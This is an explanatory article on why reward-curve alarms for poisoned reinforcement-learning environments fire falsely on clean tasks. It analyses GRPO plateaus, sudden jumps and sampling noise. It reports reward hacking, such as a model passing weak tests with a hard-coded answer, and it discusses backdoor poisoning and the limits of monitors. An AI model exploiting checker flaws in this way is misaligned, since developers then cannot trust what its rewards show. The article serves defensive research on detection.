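# False alarms from sudden and uneven learning on clean tasks when monitoring reinforcement learning for poisoned environments

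## What is a reward-curve alarm, and when is it false?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a training algorithm makes the passing attempts more likely. Developers can plot each task's score during training. A reward-curve alarm is a rule that flags a task when this plot has an unusual shape, because somebody may have tampered with the task or the program that marks it. The alarm is false if nobody has tampered with either.

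Clean tasks can also have unusual reward curves. On some, reward stays near zero for a long stretch, and then the model masters the task within a few steps. A rule based on smooth progress will flag these tasks.

### One task, from prompt to update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models after their initial training. Earlier methods scored a model's answers with a second model that had learned human preferences. RLVR replaces that second model with a program that checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models are now built on RLVR.

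A task is one prompt together with its checker, and tasks that share a checker or a setting form an environment. For example, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) published 974 short Python problems, called MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. One of the prompts is to write a function that determines whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The number 73 qualifies because twice 37 is 74. The checker is the three tests that come with the prompt, which require the function to return false for 70 and 23 and true for 73.

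During training, the model writes several programs, called rollouts, for the same prompt. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used eight rollouts per prompt to train small coding models on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. The checker runs each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it does not. If two of the eight pass, the measured pass rate at that step is 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the model, so the pass rate may be different the next time the prompt is used. The pass rate before any reinforcement learning is the initial pass rate, p0.

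The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With two passes in eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. With one pass in eight, the pass gets +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly when it occurs.

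If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt at that step. This is common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no variation in reward at 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or about 59%, in a standard GRPO run on competition mathematics with groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) works around the problem by sampling extra prompts and discarding those whose groups all pass or all fail. Between the two extremes, the signal varies with the pass rate p. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) derived a measure of how much a model can learn from a prompt. It is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1.

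### Why watch the curves

A poisoned environment is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that training on it instils unwanted behaviour. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning through verifiable rewards works. Reward hacking, by contrast, needs no attacker. The model gains reward through a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task. For instance, a function that returns true only for 73 would pass all three tests in the example above.

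Developers have some reason to worry about where their environments come from. The research group Epoch AI describes these environments as central to how the leading laboratories train their models, and cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Many come from outside suppliers. The Information describes many startups that build imitation office software for models to practise on, and notes that individual teams or researchers inside a laboratory often sign their own contracts with suppliers, which probably makes central vetting harder.

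Reward curves are attractive to monitor because training already computes the rewards, so tracking them takes almost no extra work. They could also plausibly reveal a faulty checker, since the reward may rise unusually fast if the checker accepts something easier than the stated task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an effect of this kind with an arithmetic checker that accepted near misses. By about step 50, almost every rollout earned the reward. This result covers only one controlled fault on one kind of task, and it doesn't show whether rewards on clean tasks ever rise as fast.

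The reward curve for a single task is coarse. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics prompts with eight rollouts each, and each prompt came up about 6.7 times on average over 120 steps. A typical curve therefore has six or seven points, each with only nine possible values, from 0/8 to 8/8. If a task's true pass rate stays at one half, sampling eight rollouts gives a measured pass rate with a standard deviation of 0.18. An environment's curve is smoother because it averages over many tasks, but the average can hide a change in one altered task. The curve also depends on which groups of rollouts are logged. Chakma and colleagues recorded every group, including those that gave no learning signal. A log that kept only the groups that passed the *DAPO* filter would contain no zeros, so a task stuck at zero would be missing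 from it.

### Three simple alarms

A developer with nothing but logged rewards could start with any of three rules.

The own-history alarm takes the mean and standard deviation of a task's earlier rewards and fires when the latest reward is more than a set number of standard deviations, say three, above that mean. Suppose a hard task has come up ten times, with eight attempts each time, and only one attempt has passed. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.0375. Another visit with one pass would be three standard deviations above the mean, and a visit with two passes would be more than six above it. If the task had never been solved, the standard deviation would be zero, and the number of standard deviations between a first success and the mean would be undefined. Any practical version therefore needs a minimum standard deviation, and the choice of minimum largely determines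 how the alarm behaves on hard tasks.

The pool alarm compares each task with the other tasks in the pool rather than with its own history. It measures how much each task's pass rate has risen over a window of training, such as the last 50 steps, and flags tasks whose rise is far above the rest. When the model learns something general, such as the required answer format, the own-history alarm could fire on hundreds of tasks at once, but in the pool alarm no single task stands out because many rise together. The pool alarm can still be false, depending on how the developer defines "far above". A rule that flags the top 1% of rises will flag 100 tasks in a pool of 10,000 even if all of them are clean.

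The plateau alarm fires when a task's reward has hardly changed for longer than expected. A long stall could mean that a checker rejects honest solutions and accepts only something else, but it could equally mean that the task is hard. The alarm therefore needs a baseline for how long the reward on a clean task of that difficulty normally takes to change. Chakma and colleagues found that average reward rose even on a group of prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable, by about 0.04 per 100 steps, against 0.11 for prompts labelled learnable and 0.38 for easy ones. A gain of 0.04 is too small to show reliably in one prompt's handful of points, because a single extra pass in eight changes the reward by 0.125. Slow learning would therefore often look flat to a plateau alarm that tracks only that prompt.

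### Counting the mistakes

An alarm's false-positive rate is the share of clean tasks that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged tasks that are poisoned. The counts below are invented and assume a pool of 1,000 tasks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean tasks | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All tasks | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 49 out of 980 clean tasks, or 5%. Precision is 15 out of 64 flagged tasks, or about 23%, so roughly three out of four investigations would be of clean tasks. Precision can be low even when the false-positive rate is low, because precision also depends on how rare poison is. A task counts as flagged if the alarm fires on it at any point in the run, so an alarm that checks every task at every visit has many chances to be wrong.

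Low precision is a problem in related work. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, had a language model check a 1% sample of training transcripts for a planted behaviour. With the best prompt they found, this auditor raised 22 flags, of which one was correct (4.5% precision). The auditor read transcripts, not reward curves, and the planted behaviour came from an earlier training stage, while the reinforcement learning tasks were clean. We can therefore infer little from this figure about how any of the three alarms above would perform.

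A false positive of the alarm is a flag on a clean task. In the RLVR literature, including the work of Gupta and Joshi and of Egashira and colleagues, "false positive" usually means that a checker has accepted a wrong answer. Calling that a "checker error" avoids confusing the two.

A task counts as clean if, as far as anyone knows, its checker rewards what it is meant to reward, but sometimes nobody has looked very hard. MBPP, for example, has about three tests per task. Zhang collected 2,821 rewarded programs that passed those tests but failed a much larger set, and judged nearly half of them to be wrong (the rest included artifacts of the larger test set). No attacker was involved, so an alarm that flags such a task is mistaken about poisoning, but the developer would still want to know about the problem. A fair trial of an alarm should probably count tasks whose checkers are known to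 accept wrong answers separately, rather than in either row of the table.

### What "heavy tail" means

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than those of any exponential distribution. For a waiting time T, this means that e^(λt) · P(T > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive λ. People sometimes use the term more loosely for learning curves, meaning only that many of them look odd.

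The difference matters most for the plateau alarm. Onset time is the training step at which a task's reward first passes a stated level, such as one half. Suppose it averages 100 steps. If onset times follow an exponential distribution, about one clean task in 22,000 will not have reached that level after 1,000 steps. If they follow a power law with the same average (a minimum of 50 steps and an exponent of 2), one in 400 will not have reached it. A developer who assumed an exponential distribution and set the limit at 1,000 steps would then get about 55 times as many false alarms as planned.

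Many odd curves can appear without a heavy tail. For example, a pool that mixes easy tasks averaging 20 steps with hard tasks averaging 500 will contain many apparent outliers, but if the times in each group are exponential, the tail of the whole pool still falls off exponentially. The size of a rise cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because a pass rate cannot climb by more than 1. The strict term applies to times, which are hard to observe because from a run of 120 or 400 steps we can only tell that the slowest tasks took longer than the run.

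### What anyone has measured

As of December 2026, no known study measures the false-positive rate of a poison alarm applied to per-task reward curves from clean training. Laboratories may have unpublished figures. The closest published tests cover other signals.

The defence in *Bait* (2026) comes closest in purpose. It runs during reinforcement learning and penalises groups of rollouts when it detects a harmful reward function behind their scores. Its false-positive ratio was as high as 75% early in training, though the average fell over later epochs, and it missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups throughout. However, these figures count groups, and the defence does not use the shape of a task's reward curve.

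Other work measures when reward hacking starts. *SimHack* (2026) recorded rollouts, rewards and instances of detected hacking step by step in 325 training runs on coding problems, and found that the onset depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors against a reference onset. This is the first step at which two signals both cross a threshold: the gap between the biased reward and a clean one, and the share of high-scoring outputs that use the shortcut. A developer with a suspect environment has no clean reward, so the reference onset is useful for grading detectors in the laboratory but much less useful for catching poison in practice.

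Tracked runs on clean tasks, such as those of Chakma and colleagues, show how honest prompts progress, but they do not include an alarm. An estimate of the false-alarm rate therefore has to combine such runs with the theory of how GRPO learns and with explicit calculation, and it depends on the assumptions of all three.

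## What do the reward curves of clean tasks look like?

Some of the most abrupt reward curves recorded on clean tasks come from puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the game as a small programming language that no model could have encountered before, and generated families of new puzzles in it. In the HAS family, for example, a solution must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

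The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 742 HAS tasks. Before training, its success rate on the family was zero even with 128 attempts per task. They tried three reward schemes. When only passing every test earned a reward, the model didn't learn, because no rollout passed and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. A reward equal to the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one full pass in 10,000 attempts. The third run started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

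Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A typical HAS task therefore came up about 29 times during the plateau and averaged fewer than five successes in about 465 attempts. A plateau alarm would probably have fired on most of these tasks, and an own-history alarm would have fired on them again when their rewards jumped.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking". The word comes from supervised learning, where it means that a model generalises suddenly, long after memorising its training examples. They saw the same shape with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, on HAS, and with Qwen3-4B on REGEX, another Manufactoria family. It also appeared in BouncingSim, where the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. Reward stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.7 around step 200. That run had no warm-up, since the model could already solve a few of the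 easiest tasks, so the jump does not require a change of reward partway through training.

On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the full-pass rate was still zero at the end of training, even though the model was earning partial credit. In the REGEX run, the model mastered the tasks, but its performance collapsed as training continued.

These curves are averages over whole families, so they don't show whether the HAS tasks all jumped within the same few steps or one after another. Almost every task must have improved, though, for the average to rise from 1% to nearly 100%. The families are also unusually uniform, because a generator produced each one from a template. In an ordinary mixed pool, hard tasks come up less often and have less in common with the other tasks, and Sun and colleagues expect this to further weaken the learning signal on them.

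### The same task in different company

The HAS curve also depended on what the model had practised beforehand. Sun and colleagues ran two curricula that differed only in the middle stage. One used REGEX puzzles, which involve matching patterns much as HAS does. The other used COMPR puzzles, which are about as hard but treat the tape as a binary number. On the same HAS tasks with the same checker, the model reached almost complete mastery after REGEX but stalled at a low pass rate after COMPR.

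Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, found a similar dependence in multiplication. They trained two models for 1,000 steps to multiply pairs of numbers of equal length, with a reward for the exact product, and tested them every 25 steps on 200 fresh problems per length. The smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it practised only 3-digit or only 4-digit problems, but scored zero for the whole run when it practised only 5-digit problems. The larger model (4 billion parameters) learned 4-, 5- and 6-digit problems. Adding one digit can therefore change the curve from an early rise above 90% to a flat line at zero, and the length at which this happens depends on the model.

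Huang and colleagues then mixed lengths. With every length from 3 to 9 digits in the pool, the curves formed a staircase, with each length starting to improve shortly after the next shorter one had improved. With larger gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits only, the second length stayed on a long plateau and the longest was still at zero when training ended. They also prove theorems about when such plateaus arise. A developer could therefore turn a steady curve into a plateau by deleting some tasks that look unrelated from the pool. A baseline from an earlier run may mislead for the same reason if the mix of tasks has changed since.

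### How much of the movement is noise?

Puzzle families and long multiplication are extreme cases. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked more ordinary tasks, 1,495 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for one pass through the 7,473 training problems and saved 14 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model attempted every tracked problem 32 times.

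The mean pass rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798, but the pass rates of individual problems seemed to move much more. Li and colleagues measured each problem's span, its highest pass rate at any checkpoint minus its lowest. The mean span was 0.277, and about 55% of problems had a span of at least 0.25. If we ignore changes smaller than 0.125, the pass rate reversed direction at least once on 53% of problems and at least twice on 37%.

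However, 32 attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. Suppose a problem's true pass rate is 0.65 throughout training. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 32) ≈ 0.084

The highest of 14 independent estimates exceeds the lowest by about 3.4 standard deviations on average. A problem on which the model has learned nothing therefore has an expected span of about 0.29, slightly more than the mean span that Li and colleagues observed. Its span would be at least 0.25 nearly 80% of the time.

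The noise is smaller for problems with pass rates close to 0 or 1:

| True pass rate, constant throughout | Standard deviation of one estimate | Expected span over 14 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.088 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 0.084 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.18 |

The published counts for each difficulty band suggest that at least a third of the problems started far from 0.65, with pass rates below 0.125 or above 0.875. If every problem had kept its starting pass rate, noise alone would have produced a mean span of roughly 0.2 across the whole set. The gap between that figure and the observed mean span is less than 0.1, and the general rise of 0.14 could plausibly account for it.

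The reversals are even weaker evidence. At a pass rate of 0.65, the difference between two successive estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.12 from sampling alone, so about a third of the changes between checkpoints would exceed the threshold of 0.125 by chance. When Li and colleagues doubled the threshold to 0.25, the share of problems with a reversal fell from 53% to 5%. The model may really have got worse at some of these problems for a while, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

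The rise in the mean pass rate and the lasting movement of problems out of the middle of the range are too large to be noise in the same run. Errors of 0.08 on single problems almost vanish in an average over 1,495. Of the 270 problems that started with a pass rate between 0.375 and 0.625, 59% were still in that band at step 100, when much of the turnover was probably noise, but only 21% were there at the end. The order of difficulty changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between starting and final pass rates. A problem's starting pass rate therefore predicts fairly well whether it will be among the harder ones later, but it is a poor predictor of the later pass rate itself.

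Pass rates in a live training log with eight rollouts per visit are twice as noisy as those with 32, so a swing from 4/8 to 7/8 and back is unremarkable. For an ordinary task of middling difficulty, most of the apparent irregularity in the reward curve is likely to be sampling error. That explanation does not apply to the plateaus in the HAS and multiplication runs, because sampling error is small when a task's pass rate is close to zero.

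### A whole pool before and after

Few tasks stay at zero in that study because GSM8K is too easy for its model. *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a harder pool of 14,116 competition-style mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem eight times before training and again after one epoch of the paper's method. Before training, it failed all eight attempts on 37.6% of the problems and had a pass rate of about three-quarters or more on another 9.1%. After the epoch, those shares were 29.6% and 34.4%. Most of the change was therefore growth in the group with high pass rates, while the group with no successes shrank by only about a fifth.

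A problem that the model solves one time in ten will show no successes in eight attempts 43% of the time, so many of the "unsolved" problems were probably just hard. If the model had tried every problem again without any training, some would have left the unsolved group and others would have entered it. The net fall of 8 percentage points is large enough to be a real change.

The method trains on all the problems of intermediate difficulty but only a tenth of the unsolved ones, which is about 530 problems if it uses the same tenth in every phase, as in the published algorithm. The unsolved group shrank by about 1,130, so at least half of the net improvement must have come from problems that the model had not practised. In a log, such a problem would show zeros at one visit and successes at the next, with nothing in between to explain the change.

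### Tasks that stay low despite some successes

Reward can plateau for a long time because the model never finds a correct answer, but Chen, He and Zhao (2026) showed in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that it can also plateau when the model does find one. They trained three models, three times each, on hard mathematics problems, defined as those with an initial pass rate below 10%. They called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but had a pass rate below 10% at the end, measured over 32 attempts.

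| Model | Unlearnable in all three runs | Learned in all three runs | No success during at least one run | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, should contain the problems that had some success in every run but ended up learned in one run and not in another. These make up about a fifth of the hard problems for two of the three models, and the shape of their reward curves depended partly on chance.

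Chen and colleagues tried to make the unlearnable problems learnable. They made each one contribute exactly one correct and seven incorrect rollouts to every update, replaying old successes if necessary. They also loosened the limits on how far an update can move the model, and tried groups of 64 rollouts. None of these changes closed the gap. The best clue to why was that correct answers to unlearnable problems would produce updates that had little in common with those from anything else in the training set. For easy problems, the updates pointed in similar directions, so practice on one helped with others.

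"Unlearnable" may be too strong a word, though. In the five runs where Chakma and colleagues saw slow average progress on problems with this label, every one of the 156 unlearnable prompts produced a group of rollouts with differing rewards at some point. All eight rollouts got the same reward more often for unlearnable prompts (68.2% of appearances) than for learnable (53.2%) or easy ones (21.3%). But too few useful updates can't fully explain the slow progress, because 35 of the unlearnable prompts received at least as many as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

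A simple formula in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) connects these shares to pass rates. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts all pass or all fail with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all of them fail is under 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 92% at 0.01. The 68.2% for unlearnable prompts is what we would see if they all had a constant pass rate of just under 5%. Over seven visits to such a prompt, two or three would typically include a success, usually only one in the eight attempts.

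Uniform groups also shift from all failures toward all passes as training goes on. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy during training on each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a standard variant of GRPO, accuracy quickly became high on some problems but was still low on others after extensive training. With the paper's proposed exploration method, prompts whose rollouts all failed became rarer, while prompts whose rollouts all passed became more common. The number of prompts without a learning signal can therefore hold steady while the model is learning a good deal, because newly mastered tasks replace the ones it used to fail.

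Reward on some hard tasks rises late, and not always for good reasons. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that with longer training, reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on validation problems fell. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes runs that trained a model repeatedly on one problem. In the plotted example, reward on the hard problem reached a high level only after the model had drifted much further from its starting point than it did on easy or medium problems. The model also showed bad habits on some other hard problems. On a geometry question that required several steps of reasoning, it simply wrote "40", which was correct and earned the reward. As with the weak MBPP tests, an alarm here would be false but still useful.

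### Gains that disappear

The collapse of the REGEX run is a dramatic reversal, and milder ones seem to be common in long runs. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints and counts the validation problems that only the later one solves (learning) and those that only the earlier one solves (forgetting). Learning outpaces forgetting early in training. Later, forgetting catches up and sometimes overtakes learning, so total accuracy can stay flat while individual problems keep switching between solved and unsolved.

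Chance successes and failures would produce some of this turnover, but studies with more attempts per problem give stronger evidence. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts before training. The model could solve some of them by the second epoch, but by epoch 20 it could no longer solve part of those. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, also used 256 attempts per problem. Late in training, models trained with three standard methods solved an average of 6.7 to 8.6 of the 2024 AIME problems more than 5% of the time, compared with 10.9 under the team's own method. The models trained with standard methods had gradually stopped solving problems of medium difficulty that they used to solve.

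All three studies measured performance on problems outside the training set. Performance might decline less on training tasks, since the model keeps training on them, and REGEX is the only clear example here of a collapse on training tasks.

### Jumps that many tasks share

Several harmless events can move many tasks together.

Reward can jump suddenly when the model learns a skill that the tasks share. The BouncingSim run contained six families of 1,000 tasks each, with features such as rotating boxes, gravity and multiple balls. Average reward across the families jumped around step 200, and the trained model later scored roughly 70% to 85% across the families on fresh tasks of the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the model learning to write stable code for elastic collisions, which every family requires.

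A curriculum switch also moves the average, because it changes which tasks the average covers. Sudalairaj and colleagues presented problems in three phases from easy to hard and then repeated the sequence. Mean reward climbed from 0.50 to a peak of 0.72 in the easiest phase, and the hardest phase ended at 0.26. When the second epoch returned to the easy problems, mean reward started at 0.74. A developer who plotted only the average would have seen it almost triple from one phase to the next, although no task had suddenly become easier. Separate curves for each task would avoid this false alarm.

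Developers can also change the reward itself. When Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with the all-or-nothing reward, they changed the scale for all 742 HAS tasks at once. A program that passed nine tests out of ten would have scored 0.9 before the switch and 0 after.

Two other causes are likely, though the support for them here is reasoning rather than recorded curves. The first is answer format. Suppose a checker accepts only answers inside a box, and the model uses the box in 40% of its rollouts. No task can have a pass rate much above 0.4. Once the model learns to use the box every time, the pass rate on every task it could already solve could rise to nearly 1. The second is the limit on response length. A rollout that reaches the limit before giving an answer usually gets no reward, so raising the limit could increase the pass rates of many long tasks together. Zheng and colleagues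 saw one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reach its maximum response length early in training, a situation where a higher limit might help.

Developers know when they changed a curriculum, a reward or a length limit, so they can discount the jumps that follow. They have no such record of when a model learns a skill or a format, and the jumps this causes are also the hardest to tell apart from those caused by a bad checker. The tasks in an environment may all depend on one skill, but they may also share one checker, and a model that discovers a flaw in that checker could improve on all of them at once, as in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues. A jump shared across many unrelated environments is therefore more reassuring than one confined to a single environment.

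### Four shapes

Clean reward curves fall roughly into four types. The alarms in the table are the three simple ones: own-history, pool and plateau.

| Shape | Example on clean tasks | Alarm most likely to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Average over the GSM8K problems of Li and colleagues | Usually none, though the pool alarm may flag the fastest |
| Plateau, then jump | HAS after about 450 steps; BouncingSim near step 200 | Plateau alarm first, then own-history alarm |
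| Permanent plateau | PREPEND; 5-digit multiplication with the smaller model of Huang and colleagues | Plateau alarm |
| Reversal | REGEX after continued training | None during the fall; plateau alarm if reward then stays flat |

None of these studies reports what share of the tasks in a mixed pool follows each shape, and several of the examples are averages over a family of tasks. Whether a plateau looks permanent or ends in a jump also depends on when training stops. If Sun and colleagues had ended their HAS run 400 steps after the warm-up, its reward curve would have looked just like the one for PREPEND.

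## Why does a clean task stay near zero and then rise quickly?

A long plateau followed by a quick rise can occur when nothing is wrong with the task or its checker, and even the simplest mathematical model of reinforcement learning produces this pattern. The AI being trained learns from its successes, so it learns slowly while they are rare. As successes become more common it learns faster, which makes them more common still.

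### One task with one adjustable number

Suppose training can change only one number, θ, which sets the pass rate p on a single task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A logit is such a number. A logit of 0 gives a pass rate of 50%, −4.6 gives about 1%, and −6.9 gives about 0.1%.

Basic policy-gradient training, which is older and simpler than GRPO, changes the logit after each rollout by

learning rate × reward × slope of the log-probability of the outcome

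A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the logit θ. A pass has a reward of 1, so it changes θ in proportion to the slope of log p with respect to θ, which is 1 − p. Passes occur with probability p, so the expected change in θ is proportional to p(1 − p).

A small change in θ then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The pass rate therefore grows at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

where t is in units of one over the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit is ten updates. (This learning rate acts directly on the logit, so the units don't convert into steps of a real run.) At a pass rate of 0.001, growth is about one millionth per unit. At one half it is a sixteenth per unit, more than 60,000 times faster. One factor of p is there because passes are rare, and the other because a given push to the logit barely moves a pass rate that is close to zero. Schaul, Borsa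 and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived growth of this form for a small choice problem, years before RLVR.

To find how long the plateau lasts, we integrate 1/(p²(1 − p)²), which splits into

1/p² + 1/(1 − p)² + 2/p + 2/(1 − p)

The time from an initial pass rate p0 to one half is then

T = 1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)

This gives about 13 units of time when p0 is 0.1, 108 when it is 0.01 and 1,013 when it is 0.001. The first term dominates when p0 is small, so a task with a p0 one-tenth as large takes roughly ten times as long.

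Growth depends only on the current pass rate, not on how long the task took to reach it, so the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 27 units in every case. A task that starts at 0.001 spends about 1,000 units below 0.1 before that rise. The curve is symmetric, so growth slows again near the top, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 95 units.

Supervised learning has no such wait, because the model sees the right answer every time. The logit grows at a rate of 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), and the same calculation gives 3, 6 and 8 units from the three starting points. Schaul and colleagues attribute the plateaus to the extra factor of p, which arises because a reinforcement learner generates its own training data.

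### What GRPO's normalisation changes

When passes are rare, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges the update. With very large groups the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing p(1 − p) by it leaves √(p(1 − p)). The pass rate then grows at the rate (p(1 − p))^1.5, a law that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived and solved exactly. (They track the share of wrong answers, so their equation runs in the other direction.) Their solution gives a time to one half of

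T = 2(1 − 2p0) / √(p0(1 − p0))

The wait is about 20 units when p0 is 0.01 and 63 units when p0 is 0.001. It now grows with the square root of 1/p0, so a p0 ten times lower makes the wait only about three times as long.

Real groups are small, however, and this removes most of the benefit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what happens in a group of any size. If k of G rollouts pass, the size of the GRPO update in the one-logit model is exactly the group's standard deviation:

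√(k(G − k)) / G

In a group of eight attempts, the update is largest, at 0.50, when half of them pass. A single pass gives an update of 0.33, two-thirds of the maximum, but a group with no passes gives no update. At a pass rate of 0.001, only about one group in 125 contains a pass.

With groups of eight, the expected update, averaged over all possible groups, is 54% of the large-group value at a pass rate of 0.05, about 26% at 0.01 and 8% at 0.001. When the pass rate p is far below 1/G, the expected update is close to p√(G − 1). It is therefore proportional to p, as in the basic method, and the wait is again roughly proportional to 1/p0.

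The last column below comes from integrating Bay and Yearick's expected update numerically.

| | Basic policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to one half | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| From 0.01 to one half | 108 | 20 | 44 |
| From 0.001 to one half | 1,013 | 63 | 387 |
| Rise from 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 11 | 13 |

Comparing units across columns can mislead, since a developer could choose a higher learning rate for the basic method. The ratio of plateau length to rise length is a fairer comparison. For a task that starts at 0.001, the time below 0.1 is about 38 times as long as the rise under the basic method, 5 times as long under GRPO with very large groups, and 30 times as long under GRPO with groups of eight. GRPO's normalisation therefore does little to smooth the curves of the hardest tasks at ordinary group sizes.

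### A simulation with 6,000 prompts

Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts. Each prompt had its own logit and an initial pass rate from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that a Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They ran the simulation for 150 steps with groups of eight and compared three update rules.

With GRPO, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached a mean pass rate of 0.99. With Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division by the standard deviation, they reached 0.88. The formulas predict a gap in this direction. From a pass rate of 1/64, the lowest nonzero rate that 64 attempts can record, the expected time to reach one half is about 30 units with the division and about 80 without it.

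The third rule, which redraws uniform groups as *DAPO* does, was the fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. Redrawing would shorten the plateau on a plot against training steps, because every step would then include at least one success. The model would still have to make the same rare discoveries, but the plot would not show the extra sampling needed to make them.

The simulation is little help in understanding the longest plateaus. The Llama model never solved 4% of the Big-Math problems, and these would make up about 16% of the hardest quarter. If they had started at exactly zero, they would have stayed there, and the mean for that quarter could not have passed 0.84. It did, so the simulation must have started them slightly above zero. The simulation also can't show how real tasks affect one another, because practice on one simulated prompt doesn't affect the others.

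Rad and colleagues point out that, under the equation, a task with an initial pass rate of exactly zero never improves. The model eventually mastered the HAS puzzles, which is consistent with this because 128 failures don't prove that the initial pass rate was zero, and partial credit also helped the model.

### How partial credit can add a second plateau

Partial credit does not always shorten the wait for a complete solution. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The model initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time.

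In basic policy-gradient training, each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. At the start, the average reward is about 0.15. The best answer has the largest advantage, but the second-best answer, worth 0.9, is five times as likely, so its logit grows more than four times as fast. The model moves towards the second-best answer and gets stuck there, and it took over 7,000 iterations to escape.

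In this case, a plot of reward would show an early rise to about 0.9 and then a very long plateau, while a plot of perfect solutions would show a long stretch near zero and then a late jump. Something similar may explain why progress levelled off with almost no full passes when Sun and colleagues trained on partial credit alone, but nobody has tested this.

Mei and Osband's alternative rule gives extra weight to answers that are both unexpectedly good and rare, and it left the plateau much faster from the same start. The length of a plateau therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. But their rule would not remove the wait in the one-logit model, because the model can only learn from a rare pass when it occurs, even if that pass gets full weight.

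### From one logit to a shared model

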